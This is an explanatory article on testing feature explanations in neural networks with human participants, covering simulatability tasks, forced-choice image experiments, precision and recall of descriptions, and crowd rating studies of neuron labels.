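# Testing feature explanations on people: can a reader of the description predict what the network does?

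## What a feature explanation claims and how a person can test it

A feature explanation is a short written description, such as "fires on legal citations", of what makes one internal part of a neural network respond, or of what that part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these descriptions to label the parts of language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models now write most of the descriptions and also grade them. In a smaller group of experiments, people test a description by reading it, looking at an input, and predicting what the network will do with that input.

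### Units, activations and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes in. A unit is one quantity inside the network that someone might describe. Its activation is the number it produces on a given input, and when that number is high, the unit responds strongly, or "fires". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat any function that turns an input into a single number as a unit, including a neuron, a feature map in an image network (one filter's responses across the picture, averaged into one number) and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. In a language model, a unit has a separate activation at every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

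Individual neurons are often hard to describe because many of them respond to unrelated things. Nguyen, McLean and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, mention a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built at OpenAI, an encoder takes the list of numbers x from one layer of the model and computes

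z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

where W_enc is a matrix and b a vector, both learned in training. The list z is far longer than x, and TopK keeps its k largest entries and sets all the others to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original as x̂ = W_dec z + b, and training shrinks the squared difference between x and x̂. Each position in z is one feature. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues had 16 million of them and worked on the internal state of GPT-4.

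The case for SAE features over neurons is less settled than it was. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in one type of layer form as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features do. Single neurons are therefore still worth describing, and the tests below apply to both.

### Why models write and grade the descriptions

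At one minute per feature, a person would need about 270,000 hours to describe 16 million features. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the vast majority scored poorly on OpenAI's own measure. The number of units to describe has grown since then. The second release of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

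In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a three-step pipeline. First, they run the model on a 10-million-token text sample and record which features activate where. Next, they give an "explainer" language model 40 activating examples of a feature, and it writes a description. Each example is 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked. Finally, a "scorer" model uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

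Testing descriptions on people is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated that paying three raters to label every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for one description of one unit. Most studies with people are therefore small, and in some of them people write descriptions as well as read them. The instructions to annotators in *C2R* (2026) are a fair guide to what a description should be: one sentence of at most 30 words, neither too specific nor too broad, that covers all the highlighted activating words.

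### What a description commits its author to

Most feature descriptions are about inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng say such a description should approximate, in human-readable form, the function from input to activation. A reader should be able to tell from it which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. It is easy to forget the inputs that do not when every example on the screen activates the feature.

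A test can ask the reader to predict how strongly a feature activates, or only whether it activates. Paulo and colleagues argue for the yes-or-no question because the texts that activate an SAE feature make up less than 0.01% of the relevant ones, which means that most of the variation is in whether the feature activates at all.

Other descriptions are about how a feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple pattern in the input explains when it fires. To test such a description, a researcher has to switch the feature on or off and see how the model's text changes.

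### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Similarly, a unit is simulatable when a person can predict its activation on new inputs. The simulator is the person or other model that makes the prediction.

The two standard tests come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which also ranks tests by how closely they resemble real use. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and a new input and predicts the response. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the response to one input and reasons about an altered version. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates both with a model that decides on loans. Someone who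 guesses whether the model will approve an application is doing forward simulation. A rejected applicant who asks how a change to the application would affect the decision is doing counterfactual simulation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to find the change that would produce a desired output. Because open-ended answers are hard to collect in bulk, Hase and Bansal instead made the change themselves and asked people to predict the result. For a unit, an experimenter might tell people that the feature fires on "don't stop the car" and ask whether it will still fire on "please stop the car".

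### Four tasks for a person

The easiest task to run is a rating. The person sees a description next to the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and judges how well the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng consider this perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions of neurons. It measures the person's opinion of how well the description fits a handful of extreme cases. It involves no prediction, since every input shown is already known to activate the unit.

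In a forced-choice task, a person sees two inputs and must pick the one that activates the unit, so guessing gives 50%. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this task with photographs, using a set of reference images as the explanation, with no written description. Without the reference images, people did little better than chance. The experimenters drew each pair from the top and bottom of the activation range to find the best performance people could reach. A high score therefore means that the explanation separates strong activation from almost none, but it doesn't show how well people would do on inputs in the middle of the range.

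In a labelling test, a person reads a description and marks whether it applies to each of many inputs, and the researcher compares the marks with the recorded activations. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), who describe features of a medical search system in *Explanations that Transfer*, put the question plainly: "Will this neuron fire on this text?" Labelling can expose descriptions that fit inputs on which the unit doesn't fire, as well as descriptions that miss inputs on which it does. It is the most direct human test of a description of inputs, but it is expensive because it needs so many labels.

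The remaining task is to predict the whole model's output. Hase and Bansal, for instance, had students predict whether a classifier would call a film review positive or negative. The explanations in such studies usually concern one of the model's decisions, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applies the method to the reasons language models give for their own answers. Success shows that a person can anticipate the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about any single unit, because an output depends on many units at once and people can often guess the answer from the input.

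### Accuracy and gain

That last problem affects every prediction task to some degree, and the remedy is a no-explanation baseline: people do the same task without the explanation. The quantity of interest is then

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Students in Hase and Bansal's study correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs on text and 71% on tables of personal data after seeing examples of its behaviour, but before seeing any explanations. If a study reported only that people given explanations reached 71% accuracy on the tables, the explanations might have had no effect.

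Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, compute the gain item by item and also warn that an explanation can give the answer away. If it reads "the review is clearly positive", the person copies the answer and learns nothing about the model. They estimate that about 85% of the explanations people had written for a set of common-sense questions gave away the answer. Subtracting the baseline does not correct for this leakage, since it raises only the accuracy with the explanation. Hase and Bansal avoided the problem in their forward test by explaining one set of examples and testing on another. The corresponding mistake with a feature description would be to test readers on the same sentences the explainer used to write it.

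### Precision and recall: the "stop" feature

Accuracy also depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses. Suppose a feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI uses this example, adapted from Gao and colleagues, who found a similar case in OpenAI's neuron study.

Take 1,000 passages. The feature fires in 40 of them: 30 contain "don't stop" and 10 contain "won't stop". Another 120 contain "stop" in some other setting, such as "bus stop", and the feature is silent there. The remaining 840 do not contain the word. One description reads "the word stop", which is too broad. Another reads "stop after don't", which is too narrow. Two fractions capture the difference:

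precision = inputs that match the description and activate the unit ÷ all inputs that match the description

recall = inputs that match the description and activate the unit ÷ all inputs that activate the unit

The broad description matches 160 passages, and the feature fires in 40 of them, so the description's precision is 40/160, or 25%. It matches every passage where the feature fires, so its recall is 40/40, or 100%. The narrow description matches 30 passages, and the feature fires in all of them, so its precision is 30/30, or 100%. But it misses the 10 firing passages with "won't", so its recall is 30/40, or 75%.

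The last three columns show how accurate a reader would be on three different test sets if they applied each description without error.

| Description | Precision | Recall | All 1,000 passages | 40 firing, 40 random silent | 40 firing, 40 silent with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| "The word stop" | 25% | 100% | 88% | 94% | 50% |
| "Stop after don't" | 100% | 75% | 99% | 88% | 88% |

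On the full set, someone with no description who always answers "no" is right 96% of the time, because the feature is rare. A reader with the broad description is right 88% of the time, a gain of minus 8 points. On a balanced set with random silent passages, the broad description does better than the narrow one, since only about 5 of the 40 silent passages contain "stop" and could mislead the reader. If every silent passage contains "stop", the reader with the broad description does no better than chance. These results differ only because the silent passages were chosen differently.

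In a rating task, the broad description would get a perfect score because every strongly activating passage contains "stop". More generally, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng prove that the share of top examples that fit a description is its recall. In their example of a neuron that fires on pets, "animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet". Gao and colleagues warn that such broad descriptions create an "illusion" of interpretability, and that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

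### Plausible, accurate, useful

The description "the word stop" is wrong about three quarters of the passages it picks out, though it would strike most readers as a good description of the feature. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model works. A description of a unit's inputs is therefore faithful if it is accurate about when the unit activates. The confusion persists, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computation behind an output.

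Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement of explanations from any test of faithfulness, because people who could judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. This is a strong objection to ratings but a weaker one to prediction, where the reader does not judge the description and the network's recorded activation determines whether the answer was right.

An explanation's usefulness is separate from its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning. An accurate explanation can also be unhelpful. OpenAI points out that a neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences. "Fires on full stops" is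 accurate, but it doesn't help someone predict what would change if the neuron were removed.

An accurate description can still lead a reader to a wrong prediction if it includes unnecessary words. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, asked AI experts to read descriptions of features and write phrases that would or would not activate them. One feature fired on the phrase "expected to", and its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant took this addition as a condition for the feature to fire. They wrote a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means as an example that would not activate the feature, but the feature fired strongly on it.

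## Forced-choice experiments: choosing the image that activates a unit

The most carefully controlled human tests of explanations for single units use pictures instead of written descriptions. People look at pictures that strongly activate a unit in an image network, then predict which of two new pictures activates it more. Because the pictures are the explanation, the results apply only by analogy to a description such as "fires on legal citations". But the experimenters knew exactly how strongly each picture activated the unit, and some also measured how well people did with no explanation, so we can calculate how much the explanation helped.

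### Two kinds of picture

One way to explain a unit in an image network is to search a large collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most. The other is to synthesise a picture, called a feature visualization. A program starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this hundreds of times. In symbols, it looks for

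x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where f(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unlike a natural image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without some such restriction the result looks like noise. The best-known method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, holds down very fine patterns and looks for an image that still activates the unit after small shifts and rotations.

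Researchers had a good reason to prefer synthetic pictures, which should contain only what raises the unit's activation. A photograph of a dog's eye usually shows the rest of the face too, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the eye or the face. When Borowski and colleagues compared the two kinds of image, they included photographs only as a simple baseline.

### The two-image task

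The participants sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest, 60 cm from the screen. The units were feature maps from the intermediate layers of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle. The participant clicked the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

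In the first experiment, ten people who already knew this type of network judged 45 units. Each of them worked with synthetic reference images, with photographs, and with no reference images. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% without references. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images and were much more often very confident.

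In a second experiment, Borowski and colleagues also varied the number of reference images. Of the 23 participants, 13 had no background in the subject, and the experts did no better than the others. With one strongly activating image, people scored 73% if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, so the additional images helped far more when they were photographs.

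These averages combine units with very different results. For one unit, only four of the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly with photographs, but nine did with synthetic images. For another unit, the numbers were reversed. The easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, such as dogs rather than people. The hard ones had very mixed reference images, or responded to something that doesn't match any common concept. With only ten answers per unit and condition, this is a rough guide. The researchers were also often surprised when participants picked the right image, and couldn't see how the participants had done it.

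The result also held outside the laboratory. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, the type of image network that includes Inception V1.) Participants scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

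### Why photographs did better

The task favours photographs as reference images because the two test images are also photographs. If the reference images show brown dogs and one of the test images shows a brown dog, a participant can match them without working out what the unit responds to. Visual matching works to some extent in this task. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participants with a program that only measures how similar images are, and its choices agreed fairly well with people's for the early layers of one network.

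Borowski and colleagues responded to the complaint that this is unfair. They said that researchers mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, and that advocates of synthetic images had claimed these images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If that were true, the advantage should have appeared on photographs too. This is a reasonable defense of their choice of pictures, but we still don't know how much of the 92% comes from understanding the unit and how much from matching.

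One problem with synthetic images is that they are unlike anything the network normally processes. In the first experiment, they produced activations about ten times as large as those from the photographs that activated the unit most. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the synthetic images showed hardly any recognisable features.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) visualized units in the final layer of Inception V1, each of which stands for a category such as "cat". They compared the activations that these visualizations and real photographs produced in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, so the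 one for "cat" resembled a photograph of a cat no more than it resembled one of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this may explain the advantage of photographs. The evidence is indirect because they examined units in the final layer, whereas the participants had judged units in intermediate layers.

### Covering part of the image

Unlike a choice between two unrelated photographs, the main experiment of Zimmermann and colleagues required participants to know which part of an image affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and made two copies, each with a square patch 40% as wide and as high as the image. In one copy the patch covered the place where it lowered the activation most, and in the other the place where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher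 activation, which is a simple form of counterfactual simulation.

This is also the task where synthetic images should help most. If a visualization shows only a dog's eye, a viewer should realise that covering the eye matters more than covering the ears.

The researchers recruited 50 people for each of five conditions. Four of the groups saw nine reference images:

- synthetic images
- photographs
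- five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most

The fifth group saw no reference images. Each person took part in only one condition (a between-participant design), so other researchers can add a new type of picture later without rerunning the first five groups.

People chose correctly 60% of the time without reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% or 67% with each of the other types. Every type of image therefore raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. In the two-image task, photographs had raised it by roughly 40 points.

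Carelessness does not explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. People scored 60% without reference images, so they can often guess which patch matters from the photograph alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible scores 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet people who saw the reference images scored only about 4 points higher than either rule.

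Results again varied from unit to unit. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but for most units they were at chance or just above it. They tended to do better when the two patches changed the activation by very different amounts. The patches may also have made the task harder, since a square of fixed size can't cover an irregular feature exactly. Still, the photographs that made the two-image task easy did little to help people identify which part of an image a unit responds to. The synthetic images, which were supposed to show this, helped no more than the photographs.

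### Better synthetic images: the MACO study

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, thought that better synthetic images might help. They had noticed that on modern networks the 2017 method produces pictures with far more fine-grained pattern than any photograph has. Their own method, MACO, prevents this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). A MACO image has the form

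x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, r is the list of magnitudes and φ the list of phases. The program fixes r at the average for ImageNet photographs and optimises only φ. People rely mainly on phase to recognise objects, so the fixed magnitudes keep the picture natural without dictating what it shows.

The researchers tested the method with patches over photographs, as in the 2021 experiment, and recruited 191 people online. They assigned each person to one of four conditions: images from the 2017 method, MACO images, MACO images with the unimportant areas faded out, or no images. Everyone judged units from three networks in a total of 57 trials.

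Compared with the group that saw no images, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with plain MACO images and twice as high with the faded ones. For someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, doubling the odds means being right 75% of the time. Both kinds also beat the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from showing no images. The newest of the three networks, a vision transformer, was the hardest to predict.

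The study doesn't show whether MACO images would beat photographs, because no group saw photographs. It also tested only units from the output layer, where each one stands for a named category such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognises a peacock in the visualization can choose the copy in which more of the peacock is visible, and the word "peacock" alone might have worked as well as the visualization. The units in the 2021 experiment came from intermediate layers and had no such names.

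Fel and colleagues also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which left 174. Inattentive people score around 50%, and some will fall below it by luck. But a misleading explanation would also push attentive people below chance, and a rule like this would remove them from the results.

In their pilot study, they placed the patches as Zimmermann and colleagues had, one where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. The second patch often landed on the background, and people who saw no visualizations were still right 83% of the time. For the main study, they moved that patch onto another object in the photograph or another part of the same object.

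### Larger and newer networks

All but the MACO study had used Inception V1, which was by then almost a decade old. Larger networks might be easier to explain, because having more units makes it less necessary for one unit to respond to several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using the two-image task on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, at a cost of $12,000 according to Klindt and colleagues.

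Network size made no practical difference to people's scores. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. They scored slightly lower on the two most recent designs than on Inception V1. More accurate image classifiers were no easier to predict from photographs and somewhat harder to predict from synthetic images.

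Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did in all nine networks. One network had been trained to resist adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes designed to cause errors. Researchers had expected this training to produce clearer visualizations. It substantially raised scores with synthetic images, but photographs remained far more helpful.

Tests of more recent networks have not reversed the finding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) covers six vision transformers and describes their features with sparse autoencoders, so its units are closer to those researchers now study in language models. Its tasks are also different. Participants predicted where in a new image a feature would fire and described what the feature represents. Across 377 participants, the four general-purpose networks were consistently harder to interpret than conventionally trained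 networks of the same size. A network's interpretability did not correlate with its performance on other tasks.

The table lists the percentages from the studies that compared photographs with synthetic images. A dash means there is no percentage for that condition.

| Study and task | People | Photographs | Synthetic images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, two photographs, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
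| Borowski and colleagues, two photographs, second experiment (nine strong and nine weak references) | 23 | 91% | 72% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), two photographs, online | 260 | 84% | 65% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), one photograph with a patch | 250 | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), two photographs, nine networks | over 1,900 | about 80% | lower in every network | – |

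### How extreme the test images were

The high scores in the table all come from pairs of photographs at opposite ends of a unit's range. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated each unit. The strongly activating test image came from ranks 91 to 110, within the top 0.25 per cent, and the other came from the bottom 20, where images push the activation below zero.

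This let participants answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit. Some said they looked for the test image that resembled the weakly activating references and chose the other one.

Zimmermann and colleagues later varied the difficulty in their study of nine networks. They found that people's ability to predict the units "breaks down dramatically" as the test images become less extreme. The scores of about 80% therefore apply only to images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, and most photographs fall between the two.

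### Why extreme images guarantee so little

Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect trouble in the middle of the activation range. They conclude that a person who has seen the images with the highest and lowest activations, together with the two activation values, can be sure of almost nothing unless they already know a good deal about the unit.

Suppose, for example, that a unit's activation is 0 on one image and 1 on another, and that these are its lowest and highest values. Many units fit this description. One might stay near 0 on almost every other image and another near 1. Suppose the first unit's activation on a new image is 0 and the second's is 1. If a person predicts the value p, the error is p for the first unit and 1 − p for the second, so the prediction is off by at least 1/2 for at least one of them. Someone who ignores the images and always answers 1/2 is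 never off by more than 1/2.

The theorem makes this general. Let f be any unit and D any method of turning the two extreme images and their values into predictions. Then there is another unit f′ with the same extreme images and values for which

max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

where the maximum is over all possible images x. In the worst case, then, the pictures are no better than always guessing the midpoint. This is still true if the person knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its activation can only rise (or only fall) as the pixel values increase.

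A companion theorem covers the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the unit's maximum or minimum. Here too, for every unit whose activation varies, some other unit has the same extreme images but makes the same method fail. Reliable prediction is possible only under strong assumptions. One is that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number, which isn't true of any unit in an image network. For the easier question, it is also enough to know that the activation changes very slowly from one image to the next.

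Geirhos and colleagues say the theorem is consistent with the experiments, in which people answered a similar question correctly most of the time. The participants had an easier task, since they compared two hand-selected images from opposite extremes. More importantly, the theorem does not rule out success on a particular unit. The way people interpret pictures may happen to suit the units in the experiment. People would then score below chance on other units with the same extreme images. Nobody can yet tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

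The authors leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units whose responses people can predict. The forced-choice results suggest that it does, at least at the extremes, because average scores were well above chance in all nine networks. A possible explanation comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who measured how much the direction of steepest increase turns as a program begins to optimise an image for a unit. People had tended to score higher on units where it turned less, meaning that the unit behaved more like a straight-line function (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score).

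The theorem is a practical concern for units that someone has deliberately altered. The same researchers added a small circuit to Inception V1 that makes a unit respond differently to photographs and synthetic images. The unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization could show a doughnut. When they scrambled the visualizations of the whole final layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

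Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorems also apply to explanations made from the photographs in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly, since two units can share their top five or ten images and behave differently on everything else. The same reasoning applies to a written description if its author, human or machine, saw only those photographs. The description may be easier to use than the photographs, but it can't contain any information about the unit that they lacked.

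### Running the same test with words

The two-image task is easy to adapt to language models. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", participants would see two passages and choose the one that activates it more. Some would first read the description "the word stop", and others would get no description. The second group is necessary because people without an explanation often score above 50%. They scored 60% in the 2021 patch experiment and 83% in the MACO pilot. The same could easily happen with text if, for example, the activating passage often has the more unusual wording.

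Another group should read the activating examples, with the activating words marked. In the image experiments, photographs were the baseline but turned out to be the better explanation. A written description could likewise be worse than the examples, since its author usually works from a list of them that the reader could look at instead. A description does state what the examples have in common, which people who see only pictures have to work out for themselves. It might also take less time to read, so the experiment should record response times as well as accuracy. If readers of the description are less accurate than readers of the examples, the description has left out or distorted something that people could have seen in the examples.

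Test passages need to be chosen more carefully than test images. A sparse-autoencoder feature of the kind described earlier has an activation of exactly zero on nearly all text, so there is no opposite extreme, and the non-activating passage in each pair could be almost anything. In the earlier example with the description "the word stop", changing only the non-activating passages moved accuracy from 94% to 50%. A pair such as "don't stop the car" and "please stop the car" is the closest match to the patch experiment, since the two passages differ in only one place. Researchers should report accuracy separately for each kind of pair, along with how strongly the activating passages activate the feature.

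## Rating studies: does the description fit the strongest examples?

In the forced-choice experiments, people learned from pictures and had no description to read. Researchers who test written descriptions on people have mostly used the rating task, in which participants rate how well a description fits a unit's strongest examples.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran an early rating study in *Network Dissection*. A program labeled the units of an image network, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the labels. Each worker saw 15 images, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Some of the phrases came from three raters who, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), had written short phrases for each unit after looking at its top image patches. Workers accepted 91%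 of the human phrases and 71% of the program's in the deepest of the five layers, compared with 82% and 37% in the first. The human phrases give a rough ceiling, since workers sometimes rejected even descriptions that people had written from the images.

### The CLIP-Dissect crowd study

Oikarinen and Weng (2022) ran a much larger study in *CLIP-Dissect*. Their program describes a unit with a single word. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a collection, then picks the word that best fits the images that activate the unit.

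The researchers took 200 random units from each of five layers in two image networks, or every unit where a layer had fewer than 200. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each description by looking at the ten images that activated the unit most and marking their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Workers earned five cents a task and had to be in the United States with a long record of approved work.

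The average rating was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree". Layer averages ranged from 3.33 to 3.90, and the first layer of each network had the highest ratings.

Oikarinen and Weng also gave ten units per layer a word drawn at random from the list. These descriptions should have scored close to 1, but they averaged 2.61. A rater who clicked at random would average 3, so the ratings are very noisy or very generous. The real descriptions scored slightly less than one point higher than the random words, and this difference is more informative than their average of 3.57.

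Careful raters disagree too. In a smaller trial, two evaluators answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" for 500 of the same units. They gave the same answer for 68.4% of them, and one said "yes" while the other said "no" for only 2.4%.

### Rating descriptions of language-model neurons

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, used ratings to compare prompts that ask a language model to describe the neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI's original prompt listed every token with its activation. The four alternative prompts were easier to read. One, "Summary", gave the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens.

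Five authors rated the descriptions themselves, because they thought the task needed too much attention and expertise for crowd workers. Each judged one neuron from each of GPT-2's 48 layers, looking at its activations on OpenAI's website. For each neuron, they rated five descriptions from 1 to 5 and picked the best, without knowing which prompt had produced each description.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, those from the original prompt had an average rating of 3.49, and those from the Summary prompt averaged 4.31. Raters chose the Summary description as the best 32.5% of the time and the original prompt's description 14.2% of the time. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, all five prompts averaged between 4.27 and 4.40, and no difference was statistically significant.

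Both studies are dated, since few people would still describe units with one word or with GPT-3.5. But the GPT-4 result shows a problem with the method. Once most descriptions sound right, the ratings bunch near the top of the scale and no longer separate good descriptions from better ones. OpenAI had contractors rank competing descriptions, which at least forces a choice.

The high ratings also make the descriptions look better than they are. Lee and colleagues rated only neurons that had already scored fairly well on OpenAI's automated measure. When they had a language model predict the activations of such neurons from GPT-4's descriptions, the predictions correlated at only about 0.23 with the real activations, where 1 would be perfect. Some of that shortfall may come from the predicting model. Hase and Bansal found a similar mismatch in people, whose ratings of explanations did not track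 how much the explanations helped them predict.

### Judging after the fact

Raters already see what the unit responds to, so they don't make predictions that its activation could prove wrong. If a rater agrees with a bad description, the study can't detect the mistake.

The examples can also fit several descriptions equally well. Oikarinen and Weng report a unit that their program labelled "underwater", though it probably responds to something closer to blue. People who described the same unit from its top images made the same mistake. A rater looking at ten blue underwater photographs could agree with either word. Asking people to predict whether the unit will fire on a blue shirt would distinguish the two descriptions, but raters in a rating study never judge new images.

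### "Animals" for a unit that fires only on dogs

Ratings of top examples measure only recall, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng proved. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs has 4,000 of animals, including 500 of dogs, and a unit fires on every dog and on nothing else. Its ten strongest images all show dogs, so all ten fit the description "animals". Yet 3,500 of the animal photographs (87.5%) do not activate the unit.

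The table compares three descriptions of this unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of photographs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. The poodle entry in the second column assumes that the top ten are typical dogs.

| Description | Top ten that fit | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
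| "Animals" | 10 | 12.5% | 100% | 65% | 12.5% | 0.28 |
| "Dogs" | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "Poodles" | about 1 | 100% | 10% | 95.5% | 10% | 0.31 |

A rating study sees only the second column, where "animals" and "dogs" tie.

A thoughtful rater might still mark "animals" down for being vague. Oikarinen and Weng's guidelines told their two evaluators to answer "maybe" when a description was accurate but too generic. But the rater would be guessing, because ten photographs of dogs cannot show whether the unit also fires, a little less strongly, on cats.

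The same thing happens with text. OpenAI made up activation patterns with known answers as puzzles for explainer models. One of them, like the "stop" feature, marks language about stopping only when it is negated. The web page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* lists GPT-4's attempts at this puzzle. With two of the five prompts, GPT-4 missed the negation every time, producing descriptions such as "verbs related to cessation or stopping". The graders could mark these wrong because they had the correct answer, but a rater has no such answer to check against.

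Ratings measure recall only at the very top of the activation range. For the units with the clearest descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the other two groups showed something only loosely related to the description. Descriptions of simple properties, such as colours, fitted those groups better.

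Rating descriptions against only the strongest examples may favour methods that describe those examples in detail. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, caption the top images and have a language model summarise the captions. Raters chose the resulting descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of any competing method, including CLIP-Dissect. When Oikarinen and colleagues had people label images from across the activation range, CLIP-Dissect did better on average. They suspect that descriptions based on the top images are too specific to cover weaker activations. The comparison is imperfect because they used a different language model to write the summaries and most of CLIP-Dissect's lead came from one of their two networks.

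### Two sanity checks for a score

Recall is one of many possible scores for a description, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested which of them can be trusted. They checked whether each score falls, as it should, when a correct description is made too narrow or too broad.

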